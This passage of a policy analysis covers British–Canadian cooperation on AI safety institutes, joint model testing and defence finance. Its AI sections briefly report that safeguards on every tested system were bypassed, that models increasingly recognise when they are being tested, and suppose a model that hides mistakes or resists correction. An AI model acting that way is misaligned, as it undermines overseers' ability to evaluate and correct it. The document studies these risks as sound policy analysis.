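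The ministers also planned a memorandum of understanding on AI safety, but none appears to have been published. The "partnership agreement" between the two institutes that Starmer and Carney promised in June 2025 also appears to be unpublished, though it may exist as an internal document. Britain and Canada have each announced a memorandum on AI safety with Australia, so each has a more formal public arrangement with Australia than with the other.

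| Date | British–Canadian agreement | Money announced for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2024 | Memorandum on computing power | None |
| 20 May 2024 | Partnership on the science of AI safety | None |
| 15 June 2025 | Joint statement by Starmer and Carney | None |
| 9 December 2025 | Memorandum on digital government and the digital economy | None |
| 13 October 2026 | Renewed partnership on AI security | None |

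In their June 2025 statement, Carney and Starmer did fund other joint work, committing $14.8 million to biomanufacturing and $5.7 million to a cybersecurity fund.

### The arrangements with Cohere

The same statement announced the separate memoranda with Cohere. The British one, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), is voluntary and appeared the next day. Much of it covers the use of Cohere's models in the civil service and in defence. On safety, it lists "exploring research collaborations" with AISI as a possibility. Cohere promised to give its latest models to researchers on two government fellowship schemes, but did not promise to let AISI test them before release.

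Canada signed its own memorandum with Cohere on 19 August 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) presents it as a way to improve public services and build the Canadian AI industry. Carney and Starmer had said in June that Cohere would also collaborate with the Canadian institute under this memorandum.

Both governments are therefore promoting Cohere and hoping to use its products while their institutes study its safety. This is a mild conflict of interest, though probably not a very important one for frontier AI, since Cohere isn't a leading developer. The arrangements give the Canadian institute a domestic company to work with, but they don't help it examine a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

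### The two institutes

| | AI Security Institute (Britain) | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| Mandate | Test advanced models, research safeguards, advise ministers | Fund and carry out research on AI safety, advise the government |
| Budget | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $50 million over five years at its launch |
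| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small government team, with much of the research done at universities and the National Research Council |
| Access to models | Tests some leading models before release, by agreement with companies | Much more limited; Cohere has agreed to collaborate |
| Published work | Model evaluations, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Inspect testing software | Mainly research that it supports, and work on the risks of AI-generated content |

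The British annual budget and staff figures are the AI Security Institute's own, from mid-2026. If the Canadian government spread the original $50 million evenly, its institute would receive about £5 million a year, around a twelfth of AISI's regular budget. The gap will probably widen, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

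The two are also unequal in access, because AISI can test some models before release. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the best-protected systems took its experts much longer. A researcher in Montréal with only the public version of a model can find many of the same flaws, but only once the model is available to everyone.

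Canada's main strength is its academic research. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, works in Montréal, and much of the Canadian institute's money goes to university researchers through CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto. Their research is useful because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, and testing alone won't show how.

### The Alignment Project

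The clearest example of Canada funding joint work is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 to pay outside researchers to work on alignment. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that Canada would put $1 million into the $29 million fund and that Bengio would join its advisory board.

Canada contributed about 3% of the fund. In return, it joined a programme far larger than its own institute could easily have paid for, and Canadian researchers could apply for grants. Other early backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. Companies probably should help pay for research into the risks they create, but this arrangement makes some of the research dependent on the industry's goodwill.

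### How a joint test works

Britain and Canada also test models together through a ten-member network set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate the group under a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Although the new name omits "safety", the members still test for dangerous behaviour.

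The network published its third joint exercise in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It was about AI agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. All the members took part except the United States, the home of most of the leading developers. A joint test goes roughly like this:

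1. The members choose a risk and someone to lead the work. In the agent exercise, Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led on cybersecurity.
2. They choose models and tasks. They used both models with downloadable weights and models available only through their developers, with tasks from public benchmarks.
3. Teams give the tasks to the agents in a controlled setting and record what each agent does. For a leak, a task might ask the agent to answer a customer's email while another customer's details are within its reach.
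4. People or other AI models read the records and judge whether the agent completed the task and whether it behaved safely.
5. The teams compare their methods and results, look for bugs in the tests, and publish what they learned.

The comparison in the last step matters because small choices in how a test is run can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice computer system on each attempt. A team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20%, while a team that allows ten will find that the agent gets in at least once about 89% of the time. Both results are correct, but a minister who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

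In its pilot exercise of November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The teams documented their methods to see how differences in method affected the results, and debugged the code together.

The second exercise, in February 2025, produced clearer findings about the models. The members tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy. They found that safeguards could be weaker in one language than in another, and that AI judges did not always agree with human reviewers. They recommended adapting translations to local culture and giving clearer instructions to the people who grade the answers. The findings matter to Canada because it is bilingual and needs models to be safe in both English and French.

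The AI Security Institute said the agent exercise aimed to improve the science of evaluation. Its main findings were about how to test agents, and the members did not try to rank the models or certify any as safe. The result is modest, but governments need common methods before they can rely on each other's tests. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and has published its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute (2026).

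### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, but does not recommend particular policies. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides its secretariat. In their May 2024 partnership, Britain and Canada said they expected their institutes to work together on future editions. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

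The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI had kept improving quickly, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision, but remained unreliable at some tasks that look simple. Criminals and state-backed groups were already using it in cyberattacks. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The report concluded that the systems of the time were not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was to happen later.

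The most important finding for the two institutes is that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. AISI's later results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which in most runs suspected it was being tested, suggest that this problem persists.

The second edition came out before the break-ins of July 2026 and that autumn's evidence on automated research, so its judgement on loss of control may be out of date. It could still help Burnham and Carney, because ministers who doubt a warning from a company or a rival government can check it against an assessment by scientists from many countries.

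### What has happened since Liverpool

On 13 October 2026, less than four weeks after the Liverpool meeting, Evan Solomon visited London and the two governments renewed their partnership on AI security. This time they published the same text, in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They plan to:

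- work on compatible security standards for AI;
- share more information, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand;
- hold regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, risks and testing methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The Five Eyes channel could be the most valuable of these. If AISI discovers exactly how a model can help an attacker break into a power company, it can't publish the details, but Canada's cyber defenders would want them. The channel's weakness is that the United States belongs to the alliance, and in September the White House had held up AISI's access to new models.

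Parts of the renewal are less ambitious than the 2024 partnership. In May 2024 the governments said they would put measures in place for secondments, but in October 2026 they were still "exploring staff exchanges". They also dropped the explicit promise to share computing power. They may have already met some of the 2024 promises, but staff exchanges were probably not yet routine if the governments were still exploring them.

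The renewal comes closest to being a direct result of the AI sentence in Carney's readout. But its list of recent steps omits the Liverpool meeting, though it includes Burnham's speech at the United Nations, Carney's signature on an international call for control of frontier AI, and a ministerial meeting that Solomon convened on 18 September. Ministers may already have been planning the renewal when Burnham and Carney met.

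No new signed British–Canadian agreement on AI appears to have been published between the Liverpool meeting and early December 2026. The October announcement describes a renewed partnership, but neither government released a signed document with it or announced a budget or deadlines. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reported that Canada had joined a multilateral declaration in November alongside other countries and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

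Burnham made a broader offer on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries to help make frontier models safe. He did not name Canada or explain how the offer would work. AISI could most easily provide training and share testing software, and its Inspect software is already free for anyone to use. It could also run tests that another government asked for, or pass on its findings about unreleased models. That would help Canada much more, but companies give AISI those models voluntarily and might object if it shared what it learned.

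Canada already has a partnership with AISI, so it may gain less from the offer than a country with no institute. It could even lose something if AISI's experts had to divide their time among many more governments, though the additional £120 million should help.

### Expertise without power over companies

This technical work arguably matters more than anything Burnham and Carney said in Liverpool. It began under Rishi Sunak and Justin Trudeau and has continued under their successors. It also produces things people can use, such as testing software and lists of flaws for companies to fix. If two institutes agree on a method, a company will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as one laboratory's mistake.

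Critics can reply that neither institute can make a company hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a closer partnership with Canada would not have changed that.

Access to companies doesn't solve the problem either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how outside evaluators can produce useful results once companies let them in. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about both the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. AISI has similar doubts about the methods that are supposed to make models safe. According to *The Straits Times*, it told Burnham in a November letter that these methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

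Two days after the Liverpool meeting, more than 100 researchers and others proposed conditions for evaluators' independence in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). For example, evaluators should control what they publish, and should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. As a government body, AISI is in a better position to meet these conditions than many private evaluators. But OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The laboratory is separate from AISI, so this does not make AISI's tests unreliable, but it gives ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies whose models it tests.

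The institutes' lack of power over AI companies matters more for some risks than for others. If AISI finds that a new model is unusually good at attacking hospital software, British and Canadian officials can warn hospitals and help them fix the software even if the company does nothing, so sharing the result quickly could prevent harm. If AISI finds that a model hides its mistakes or resists correction, hospitals can do little about it. The company has to change the model or withhold it, and the two institutes can only ask it to do so.

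The objection that technical cooperation doesn't bind companies applies at least as strongly to the leaders' statements. Technical cooperation is more useful, because governments at least learn from it what they are dealing with. But in December 2026 neither Britain nor Canada had the legal powers to act on a bad result against a company's wishes.

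## Defence cooperation in forces, aircraft and finance

The two Liverpool readouts give much more detail on defence than on AI, naming five defence projects between them. In the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), British and Canadian forces would act together. The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) and the training base at Suffield concern building and testing equipment, while the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank (DSRB) and the Multilateral Defence Mechanism (MDM) concern paying for it.

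By the end of November 2026, Britain had welcomed Canada into GCAP as an observer, was still considering its application to the JEF, and had declined to join Canada's defence bank.

### The Joint Expeditionary Force

Britain provides the JEF's headquarters and the core of its force. The nine other members (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) add ships, aircraft or troops when they choose to, so the JEF is not a standing army. Ladurantaye dates the force to 2012, when Britain announced the idea. The force formally launched at the 2014 NATO summit in Wales with six partners. Finland and Sweden joined in 2017 and Iceland in 2021, according to Xinhua.

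NATO decides by consensus, without a vote, so any of its 32 members can stop an operation by objecting. The JEF has no such rule, so Britain can start an operation with a single willing partner. The other members can join at the start, join later or stay out, but none of them can veto what the rest do.

Acting through the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF) can save time, though perhaps less than its supporters suggest. On Christmas Day 2024 a ship damaged a power cable between Finland and Estonia. By 6 January the JEF had activated Nordic Warden, a British-led system, to watch for other ships that might threaten undersea cables. NATO announced its own Baltic patrols eight days later. NATO can move nearly as fast as the JEF when all its members share a concern. The JEF would matter more in a crisis where one or two NATO members did not want to act.

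The drawback of the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF) is that no member has promised to send forces. All ten members and Canada belong to NATO, so they have already agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Joining the JEF would give Canada no further guarantee.

Full membership would mainly give Canada a regular place in the planning. Canadian forces have trained with the JEF, and Canada joined a virtual meeting of its leaders in March 2026 as a guest. Ladurantaye cites an argument, from a commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that membership would give Canada a seat in northern European planning that NATO alone does not provide. This would benefit a country that leads NATO's brigade in Latvia and has announced more than C$35 billion of investment in defending and developing its North. General Jennie Carignan, the chief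 of Canada's defence staff, visited London over the summer for talks with JEF counterparts and spoke of "a lot of opportunities for more collaboration". Canada had turned down an earlier version of the force in 2014, before its turn away from the United States made European partners more attractive.

JEF membership would not give Canada more ships or soldiers, so a frigate sent to a JEF operation in the Baltic would be unavailable for the Pacific or the Canadian Arctic. Ladurantaye suggests the members might attach conditions, such as a financial contribution or a commitment to take part in exercises.

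The existing members of the Joint Expeditionary Force have to approve Canada's application, and they had not done so by mid-November. Their defence ministers met at Keflavik Air Base in Iceland on 2 October to advance the force's role as "a key pillar" of European security, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Joint Statement from Defence Ministers of the Joint Expeditionary Force* (2026). They discussed Canada but did not admit it.

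David Reed, a Conservative MP, later asked the British government what timetable JEF members had agreed. *Canada’s bid to join JEF still under consideration* (Allison, 2026) reports that the armed forces minister, Louise Sandher-Jones, did not give one. She said the members "continue to consider Canada's relationship with the Framework" and would keep doing so through the usual JEF processes.

Two months is a short time for ten governments to consider a new member, especially the first from outside Europe. But the "relationship" the minister mentioned could be a closer partnership without membership, which is less than Canada asked for. The JEF set a precedent for this in November 2025, when it made Ukraine an "enhanced partner". Sandher-Jones also did not repeat the British support that Carney had welcomed in Liverpool, though she may have been avoiding any suggestion that Britain was deciding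 for the other nine. In the same week as Allison's report, the members' navy chiefs signed a new agreement in Oslo.

### A fighter aircraft and a training base

Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022, aiming to have a new fighter in service by 2035. On 21 July 2026, the day after Burnham took office, the three countries' defence ministers met Canada's, David McGuinty, in London and welcomed Canada to the programme as an observer. Officials must have done most of the work on Canada's entry while Starmer was prime minister.

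In the Department of National Defence's *QUADRILATERAL Joint Statement on Canada becoming an Observer to GCAP* (2026), the ministers described a role that mostly gives Canada access to information. Canada can learn how the partners run the programme, what they want the aircraft to do, how they organise the industrial work and what security requirements participants must meet. It can also explore "wider partnering opportunities". The statement does not give Canada a vote on the design or a share of the manufacturing, and it does not commit Canada to buy the aircraft or help pay for its development.

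Observer status therefore costs little and is easy to give up. It is most useful to a government that is seriously considering joining, which can learn the security rules and the division of work before spending billions. Canada has reason to consider alternatives to the American F-35. It agreed to buy 88 of the fighters in January 2023, and Carney ordered a review of the purchase in March 2025. But GCAP could not easily replace that order, because Canada's CF-18s date from the 1980s and are unlikely to last until a new aircraft arrives in 2035 or later.

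The three partners have mixed incentives too. Additional buyers spread the cost of development over more aircraft, but additional partners also tend to want factories at home and a say in the design, which can slow a programme down. An observer makes no such demands but brings in no money. The industrial cooperation that Burnham and Carney discussed in Liverpool would go further than observing, but Carney's office reported no result.

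The British Army has trained at Suffield, on the Alberta prairie, since the early 1970s. The training area covers 2,700 square kilometres, about seven times the size of Salisbury Plain, the army's largest training area in Britain. The Canadian Press reports that British forces use Suffield for exercises and to test drones and other equipment. The empty grassland is useful for drone work because a stray drone is unlikely to hurt anybody, and an army can practise jamming radio signals there without disrupting a town's communications.

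The modernisation plan is called the BATUS Future Project, after the British Army Training Unit Suffield. Carney's office did not describe the permanent arrangement the two countries are working towards. Britain plans to spend about C$18.7 million (roughly £10 million) at Suffield through to 2031. At around £2 million a year, this could pay for upkeep and some better facilities for testing drones, but it is far too little for a major new base.

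### How the defence bank would work

The DSRB is the most ambitious of the five projects and the one Carney has put the most political effort into. Its supporters point out that many defence companies struggle to borrow. Mondaq's *Financing defence projects a sharper focus on risk sharing* cites the DSRB's president, Kevin D. Reed, as saying that some banks refuse to finance companies in the sector at all. A small firm that wins an order for drone parts may have to buy machines and hire people a year before its customer pays, which it can't do if no bank will lend to it.

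The participating states would own the bank. It would seek a AAA credit rating, the highest possible, so that it could borrow cheaply by selling bonds and pass the saving on. According to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), it would lend to member countries for their priority investments and offer guarantees that make affordable finance easier to get, including for small and medium-sized companies.

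Suppose five countries set up a bank with capital of €10 billion (these figures are invented and are not the DSRB's). They pay in €2 billion in cash and must provide the other €8 billion only if the bank cannot pay its debts.

1. The bank puts the €2 billion into safe investments and keeps it as a reserve.
2. Rating agencies look at the reserve and at the governments behind the promise, and give the bank a AAA rating.
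3. The bank sells €8 billion of bonds to investors, who accept 3% interest because they are almost certain to get their money back.
4. It lends the €8 billion at 3.3%. One borrower is a member government that would have to pay 6% if it borrowed on its own, so on a loan of €1 billion it saves €27 million a year.
5. The bank keeps the difference of 0.3 percentage points to pay its staff and add to its reserve.

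The members have put €2 billion into a reserve, and the bank has lent €8 billion. If borrowers fail to repay €500 million, the reserve covers it. The members have to pay more only if losses exceed the reserve. If every loan were lost, they would owe another €6 billion.

The members' bank could also help a small company without lending to it. If the company wanted to borrow €10 million from a commercial bank, the members' bank could promise to cover 80% of any loss. The commercial bank would then risk €2 million instead of €10 million and could charge less interest.

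Investors charge a weak borrower 6% because it might not repay. The members' bank can charge 3.3% because its members have taken on that risk, which is easy to overlook because it costs them little as long as the borrowers repay.

Canada began setting up the defence bank in January 2026, when GlobalCapital's *Canada to lead first wave of countries in creating defence bank* (2026) described it as a lender for NATO members and close allies. Eighteen countries sent representatives to negotiations that opened in Montréal on 23 March, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada hosts partners to advance establishment of the Defence, Security and Resilience* (2026). They finished the founding articles in April and unanimously chose Canada to host the headquarters. At the NATO summit in Ankara in July, the leaders of nine countries announced that they intended to establish the bank.

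Those nine signed the articles in Luxembourg on 30 November: Albania, Belgium, Canada, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine. Xinhua's *9 countries sign agreement to launch defense bank* (2026) reports that the bank has an authorised capital of €100 billion and that the members aim to open it in 2027, once they have ratified the articles. It will have a European hub in Luxembourg and regional offices in Romania and Latvia. The Brussels Times' *Belgium and partners found new defence and security bank* (2026) reports that Lithuania also intends to join as a founding member, subject to its national procedures. Other countries have extra time to join, according to a report published on the day of the signing (Withers, Jones and Papadimas, *Global defense bank launched as other nations given extra time to join*, 2026).

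The bank's €100 billion is its authorised capital, the most it may issue in shares. Members do not necessarily take up all of it or pay in cash for what they take. Luxembourg's contribution is the only national figure announced at the signing that gives a sense of scale. It will be up to €400 million, according to Tageblatt's *Nach weniger als einem Jahr steht die DSRB* (2026), which is somewhat under half a per cent of the country's yearly output. The nine founders have a combined economy of just over €5 trillion, so if all of them committed the same share as Luxembourg, the total would be a little over €20 billion. This is a rough calculation and other founders may well commit more, but it suggests that the bank will start out with much less than €100 billion.

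### Objections to the bank

Some of the sharpest criticism of the bank has come from Canada's own press. A month before the signing, the Canadian Affairs editorial *A World Bank for defence, without the world* (2026) argued that the bank's backers were small, its premise was shaky and Canada would carry most of the risk.

The complaint about risk looks sound. Canada is the only G7 member among the founders, and its economy makes up around two-fifths of their combined output. Canada and Luxembourg also have the strongest credit of the nine, which matters because the guarantee depends on each member's ability to pay in an emergency. Ukraine is fighting a war and depends on foreign aid, so investors are unlikely to give much weight to its share of the guarantee. A AAA rating would therefore rest heavily on Canada, unless the members pay in an unusually large share of the capital in cash or lend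 very cautiously. Mondaq's article says the members would not take on joint debt, which limits what each could owe, but investors would still be relying on Canada.

The benefit of borrowing through a AAA bank depends on the borrower. A government with excellent credit gains almost nothing, because it can already borrow on similar terms. Greece or Romania could gain more. Small companies could gain even more, but only if a lack of finance is what holds them back. A cheaper loan will not lead a factory to expand if it cannot find engineers or its government will not sign a long-term order.

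Supporters can point out that the World Bank and its regional counterparts have used this model for decades and very rarely lose money. They can also argue that, in return for its risk, Canada gets the headquarters, a leading role among the founders, and customers for its defence companies. Contributions to the bank count towards NATO's target of spending 5% of GDP on defence by 2035, which makes them easier to justify to a finance ministry. Belgium's finance minister, Jan Jambon, said his country had joined at the start to help shape the bank.

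These plans will have little effect until the bank has its AAA credit rating. Paperjam's *Banque de défense* reported after the signing that the bank still had to gather its resources, obtain the rating and turn political commitments into finance.

### The British plan for joint purchases

Britain's scheme is intended to reduce equipment prices, whereas the bank is intended to reduce borrowing costs. Finland, the Netherlands and Britain announced on 17 March 2026 that they were exploring the scheme. Their *Joint statement from Finland, the Netherlands, and the United Kingdom* (2026) said they wanted to combine their demand, buy jointly and make critical items such as munitions easier to get. The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, said the scheme would be open to like-minded Western partners inside and outside the EU.

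Suppose, using invented numbers, that four countries each need 250 air-defence missiles. If each orders separately, the manufacturer charges €1.2 million per missile and each country pays €300 million. If a joint fund orders all 1,000, the manufacturer can justify a second production line and charges €1 million per missile. Each country then pays €250 million, saving €50 million. The fund can also pay for the order up front and let its members repay it as the missiles arrive.

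The saving depends on the four countries wanting the same missile. If one insists on a different model, perhaps because a company at home makes it, the joint order falls to 750 and the price may go back up. A bank avoids this problem because it can lend to each country for whatever that country wants to buy, but the four could still buy incompatible missiles. Rachel Reeves, then Britain's chancellor, said in July that defence procurement in Europe was "too fragmented, expensive and slow", and cheap loans alone would not fix the fragmentation.

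Poland joined the group in July. On 6 July the four governments wrote in their *Joint statement from member countries of the Multilateral Defence Mechanism* (2026) that they aimed to move quickly to formal treaty negotiations, continue design work in the autumn and have the MDM running by 2027. A Treasury minister had named Denmark as a likely partner in the House of Lords in May, but it was not among the four. Britain has allocated C$749 million (roughly £400 million) to the scheme, according to The Canadian Press.

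| | DSRB | MDM |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Cheaper loans and guarantees | Joint purchases of equipment |
| Led by | Canada | Britain |
| Members | Albania, Belgium, Canada, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, Romania, Türkiye, Ukraine | Britain, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland |
| Money announced | €100 billion authorised capital | C$749 million from Britain |
| Legal position | Founding articles signed on 30 November 2026, awaiting ratification | Members were aiming for treaty negotiations in July 2026 |
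| Planned start | 2027 | 2027 |

An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Healey’s appointment throws open UK debate on multilateral defence funds* (2026) said the most important part of the MDM is fairly clear: its members decide which joint purchases get the money. Under SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence loan programme, the European Commission decides. The difference probably appeals to Britain, whose talks on joining SAFE broke down over the price in November 2025. The usual objection to the MDM is that nobody can say exactly how it would work. The analyst conceded that many of its mechanisms seemed "a little bit blurry" and expected the bank's supporters to call the MDM unproven.

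This answers the question of control reasonably well, but it doesn't address the practical difficulty of getting four governments that make their own rules to agree on a missile. They do share a worry about Russia, and munitions are a sensible place to start because armies are less particular about artillery shells than about fighter aircraft.

### From complementary schemes to merger talks and back

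Downing Street's "complementary" and Al Jazeera's "competing" both have something to them as descriptions of the two schemes.

The two schemes could complement each other, since neither would be well suited to the other's job. For example, if the MDM ordered 1,000 missiles from a manufacturer that bought its guidance parts from a small firm in Ontario, the firm would need money to expand, which a loan backed by the DSRB could provide.

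But Britain and Canada were also seeking members for their schemes among the same NATO allies, and each finance ministry they approached would have to fund either scheme from the same budget. By the end of November, nine countries had signed up to Canada's bank and four to Britain's mechanism, but none had signed up to both. That is what one would expect if governments saw the schemes as alternatives, however Britain and Canada described them.

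On 19 May the Treasury minister Lord Livermore told the Lords that Britain had "no current plans" to join the bank and that the MDM was its priority (Hansard, *Defence, Security and Resilience Bank Debate*, 2026).

The friendlier language dates from the NATO summit in Ankara. On 8 July Starmer and Carney issued a joint statement (UK Prime Minister's Office, *Joint statement from Prime Minister Starmer and Prime Minister Carney of Canada*, 2026). According to the text released by the Prime Minister of Canada, the two schemes could "operate in parallel", and the governments would look for ways to cooperate "where it is possible within their agreed mandates". This wording committed neither country to join or pay for the other's scheme.

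On the day of the Liverpool meeting, a senior Canadian official told reporters that the two governments were discussing a much bigger step, merging the schemes. Murray (2026) reported in *Canada in talks with U.K. about merging defence financing institutions* that Ottawa was confident of reaching an agreement on a joint institution, though possibly not that week. A few days earlier, British newspapers had reported that the new chancellor, John Healey, was considering joining the bank. Neither readout of the meeting mentioned a merger, and Downing Street's term, "complementary", turned out to be more accurate than the Canadian talk of one.

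On 25 October the two governments announced that they had "mutually concluded" it was best to develop "two distinct but complementary institutions", and would draw up a framework for cooperation between them. The Canadian Press' *U.K. opts against joining Canada-led defence bank, pledges co-operation* (2026) reported that Canada had tried for months to persuade Britain to join the bank, and that Britain had turned it down. Reuters' *Britain will not join Canada-led defense bank initiative* (2026) called the decision a setback for the bank.

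The phrase "mutually concluded" is hard to reconcile with the Canadian official's confidence five weeks earlier. The Canadian government had wanted one institution and accepted two, presumably because a joint announcement looked better than a British refusal.

The governments did not publicly explain why the merger failed, but there were two likely obstacles. First, Britain's economy is larger than Canada's, so if members' shares followed the size of their economies, Britain would have become the biggest guarantor of a bank that another country had designed and would host. Second, Canada had limited its room for compromise in July, when Carney's office said that the articles negotiated in Montréal were "the only basis" for the bank. A merger would have meant reopening those articles while eight other governments were preparing to sign them. Otherwise, Britain would have had to join the bank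 on the existing terms.

Britain's absence weakens the bank, because a guarantee from a second G7 country would have reassured investors and reduced Canada's share of the risk. The other founders signed without Britain five weeks later. The framework for cooperation could still be useful, especially if it lets companies in one group of countries benefit from the other group's scheme.

### Where AI comes in

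Neither Liverpool readout announces a joint military AI project. Parts of the defence projects involve AI, but nobody presented any of them as an AI project.

The clearest use of AI is in the JEF's Nordic Warden, which combines information from several sources, including the positions that ships broadcast, and estimates how much of a threat each ship poses. If a ship looks risky, the system alerts the JEF's members. This is a sensible use of AI, since no team of sailors could watch every tanker in the Baltic, and people still decide what to do about an alert. At Suffield, some of the drones that Britain tests may be able to navigate or find targets without an operator, though neither government has said so. The GCAP partners expect their fighter's computers to sort through far more data than a pilot could. The DSRB could lend to defence AI companies, but Carney's office has only included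 AI in a list of sectors in which the bank might lead to new partnerships, which is far from a plan.

In September 2024 the defence research agencies of Britain, Canada and the United States agreed to work together on subjects including AI and cybersecurity.

On 22 September, six days after the Liverpool meeting, Burnham announced a more specific agreement in New York. It was a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, meaning machines that can carry out tasks without continuous human control. According to Koopman (2026), in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*, the Defence Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce is responsible for the British side and the Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for the American side. The Ministry of Defence had launched the taskforce earlier in the year with £100 million to get AI into use across the armed forces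 more quickly.

The two bodies are to speed up the deployment of AI and autonomous systems that are "trusted" and "interoperable", which means British and American equipment can exchange data and work together. Koopman lists the main aims as deterrence and the protection of critical infrastructure, including airspace and sea lanes. The agreement identifies the responsible office in Washington, but the Canadian readout's sentence on AI names no office.

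The American agreement was less finished than some of the coverage implied. Koopman's headline has Burnham and Trump striking a deal, but Burnham told the UN General Assembly that evening that "we are developing" a partnership. According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), he gave no further detail in the speech. The £100 million is for the British taskforce, not the joint work.

The United States has most of the leading AI companies and by far the largest defence budget in NATO, so British forces have more to gain from working with the Americans on AI than with Canada. But doing so makes Britain more dependent on the United States, a concern Koopman also raises. If British drones and surveillance systems run on American models, an American government unhappy with Britain could restrict updates or delay access to new versions. The White House's brief hold on British access to new models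 that autumn concerned safety testing, but it showed that Washington was willing to put its own security first even with a close ally.

The same problem is more acute for Canada. It runs North America's air defence jointly with the United States through NORAD, a shared military command, and needs systems that can exchange data with American ones however bad the trade dispute becomes. Working with Britain on military AI would not remove that need, but it could give Canada a second source of expertise and another place to test systems. The JEF may be the easiest place to begin. If its ten members let Canada in, Canadian forces will probably work with Nordic Warden or something like it, and the two countries will be using military AI together without having announced a project.

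## British and Canadian influence on international AI rules

Six days after the Liverpool meeting, Burnham went to New York and offered Britain as an "honest broker" on AI. Carney had spent much of the year urging middle powers to work together. Both want their countries to help write the rules for a technology that mostly belongs to others, but they differ on how.

A middle power in Carney's sense gains influence by joining with others until the group is too big to ignore. An honest broker may have little power of its own, but it gains influence because parties that distrust each other both trust it. Algeria, for example, brokered the 1981 deal that freed 52 American hostages held in Iran. The two roles can conflict, since countries that organise to bargain with Washington are no longer neutral.

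Neither role gives a government legal authority over the leading AI companies, which the United States and China have. An American official can have a model taken offline within hours by sending the company a letter, as happened in June 2026.

### Burnham's speech and Trump's refusal

Burnham raised the idea with reporters just before the UN General Assembly. According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), he said that warnings from knowledgeable people had made him think again about AI, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger". He also wanted to assure Trump, before their upcoming meeting, that Britain would take a measured approach.

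On the evening of 22 September, Burnham told the Assembly that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports. He based his case for Britain mostly on its relationships, saying that it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, and works with China, India and Brazil. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham: Storbritannia vil lede utvikling av globale KI-standarder*, a Norwegian report, adds that he mentioned Britain's places on the UN Security Council, in the Commonwealth and in the CPTPP trade pact.

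Trump had spoken in the same hall a few hours earlier. He said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said that if AI caused trouble, the Department of Justice would deal with it under existing law.

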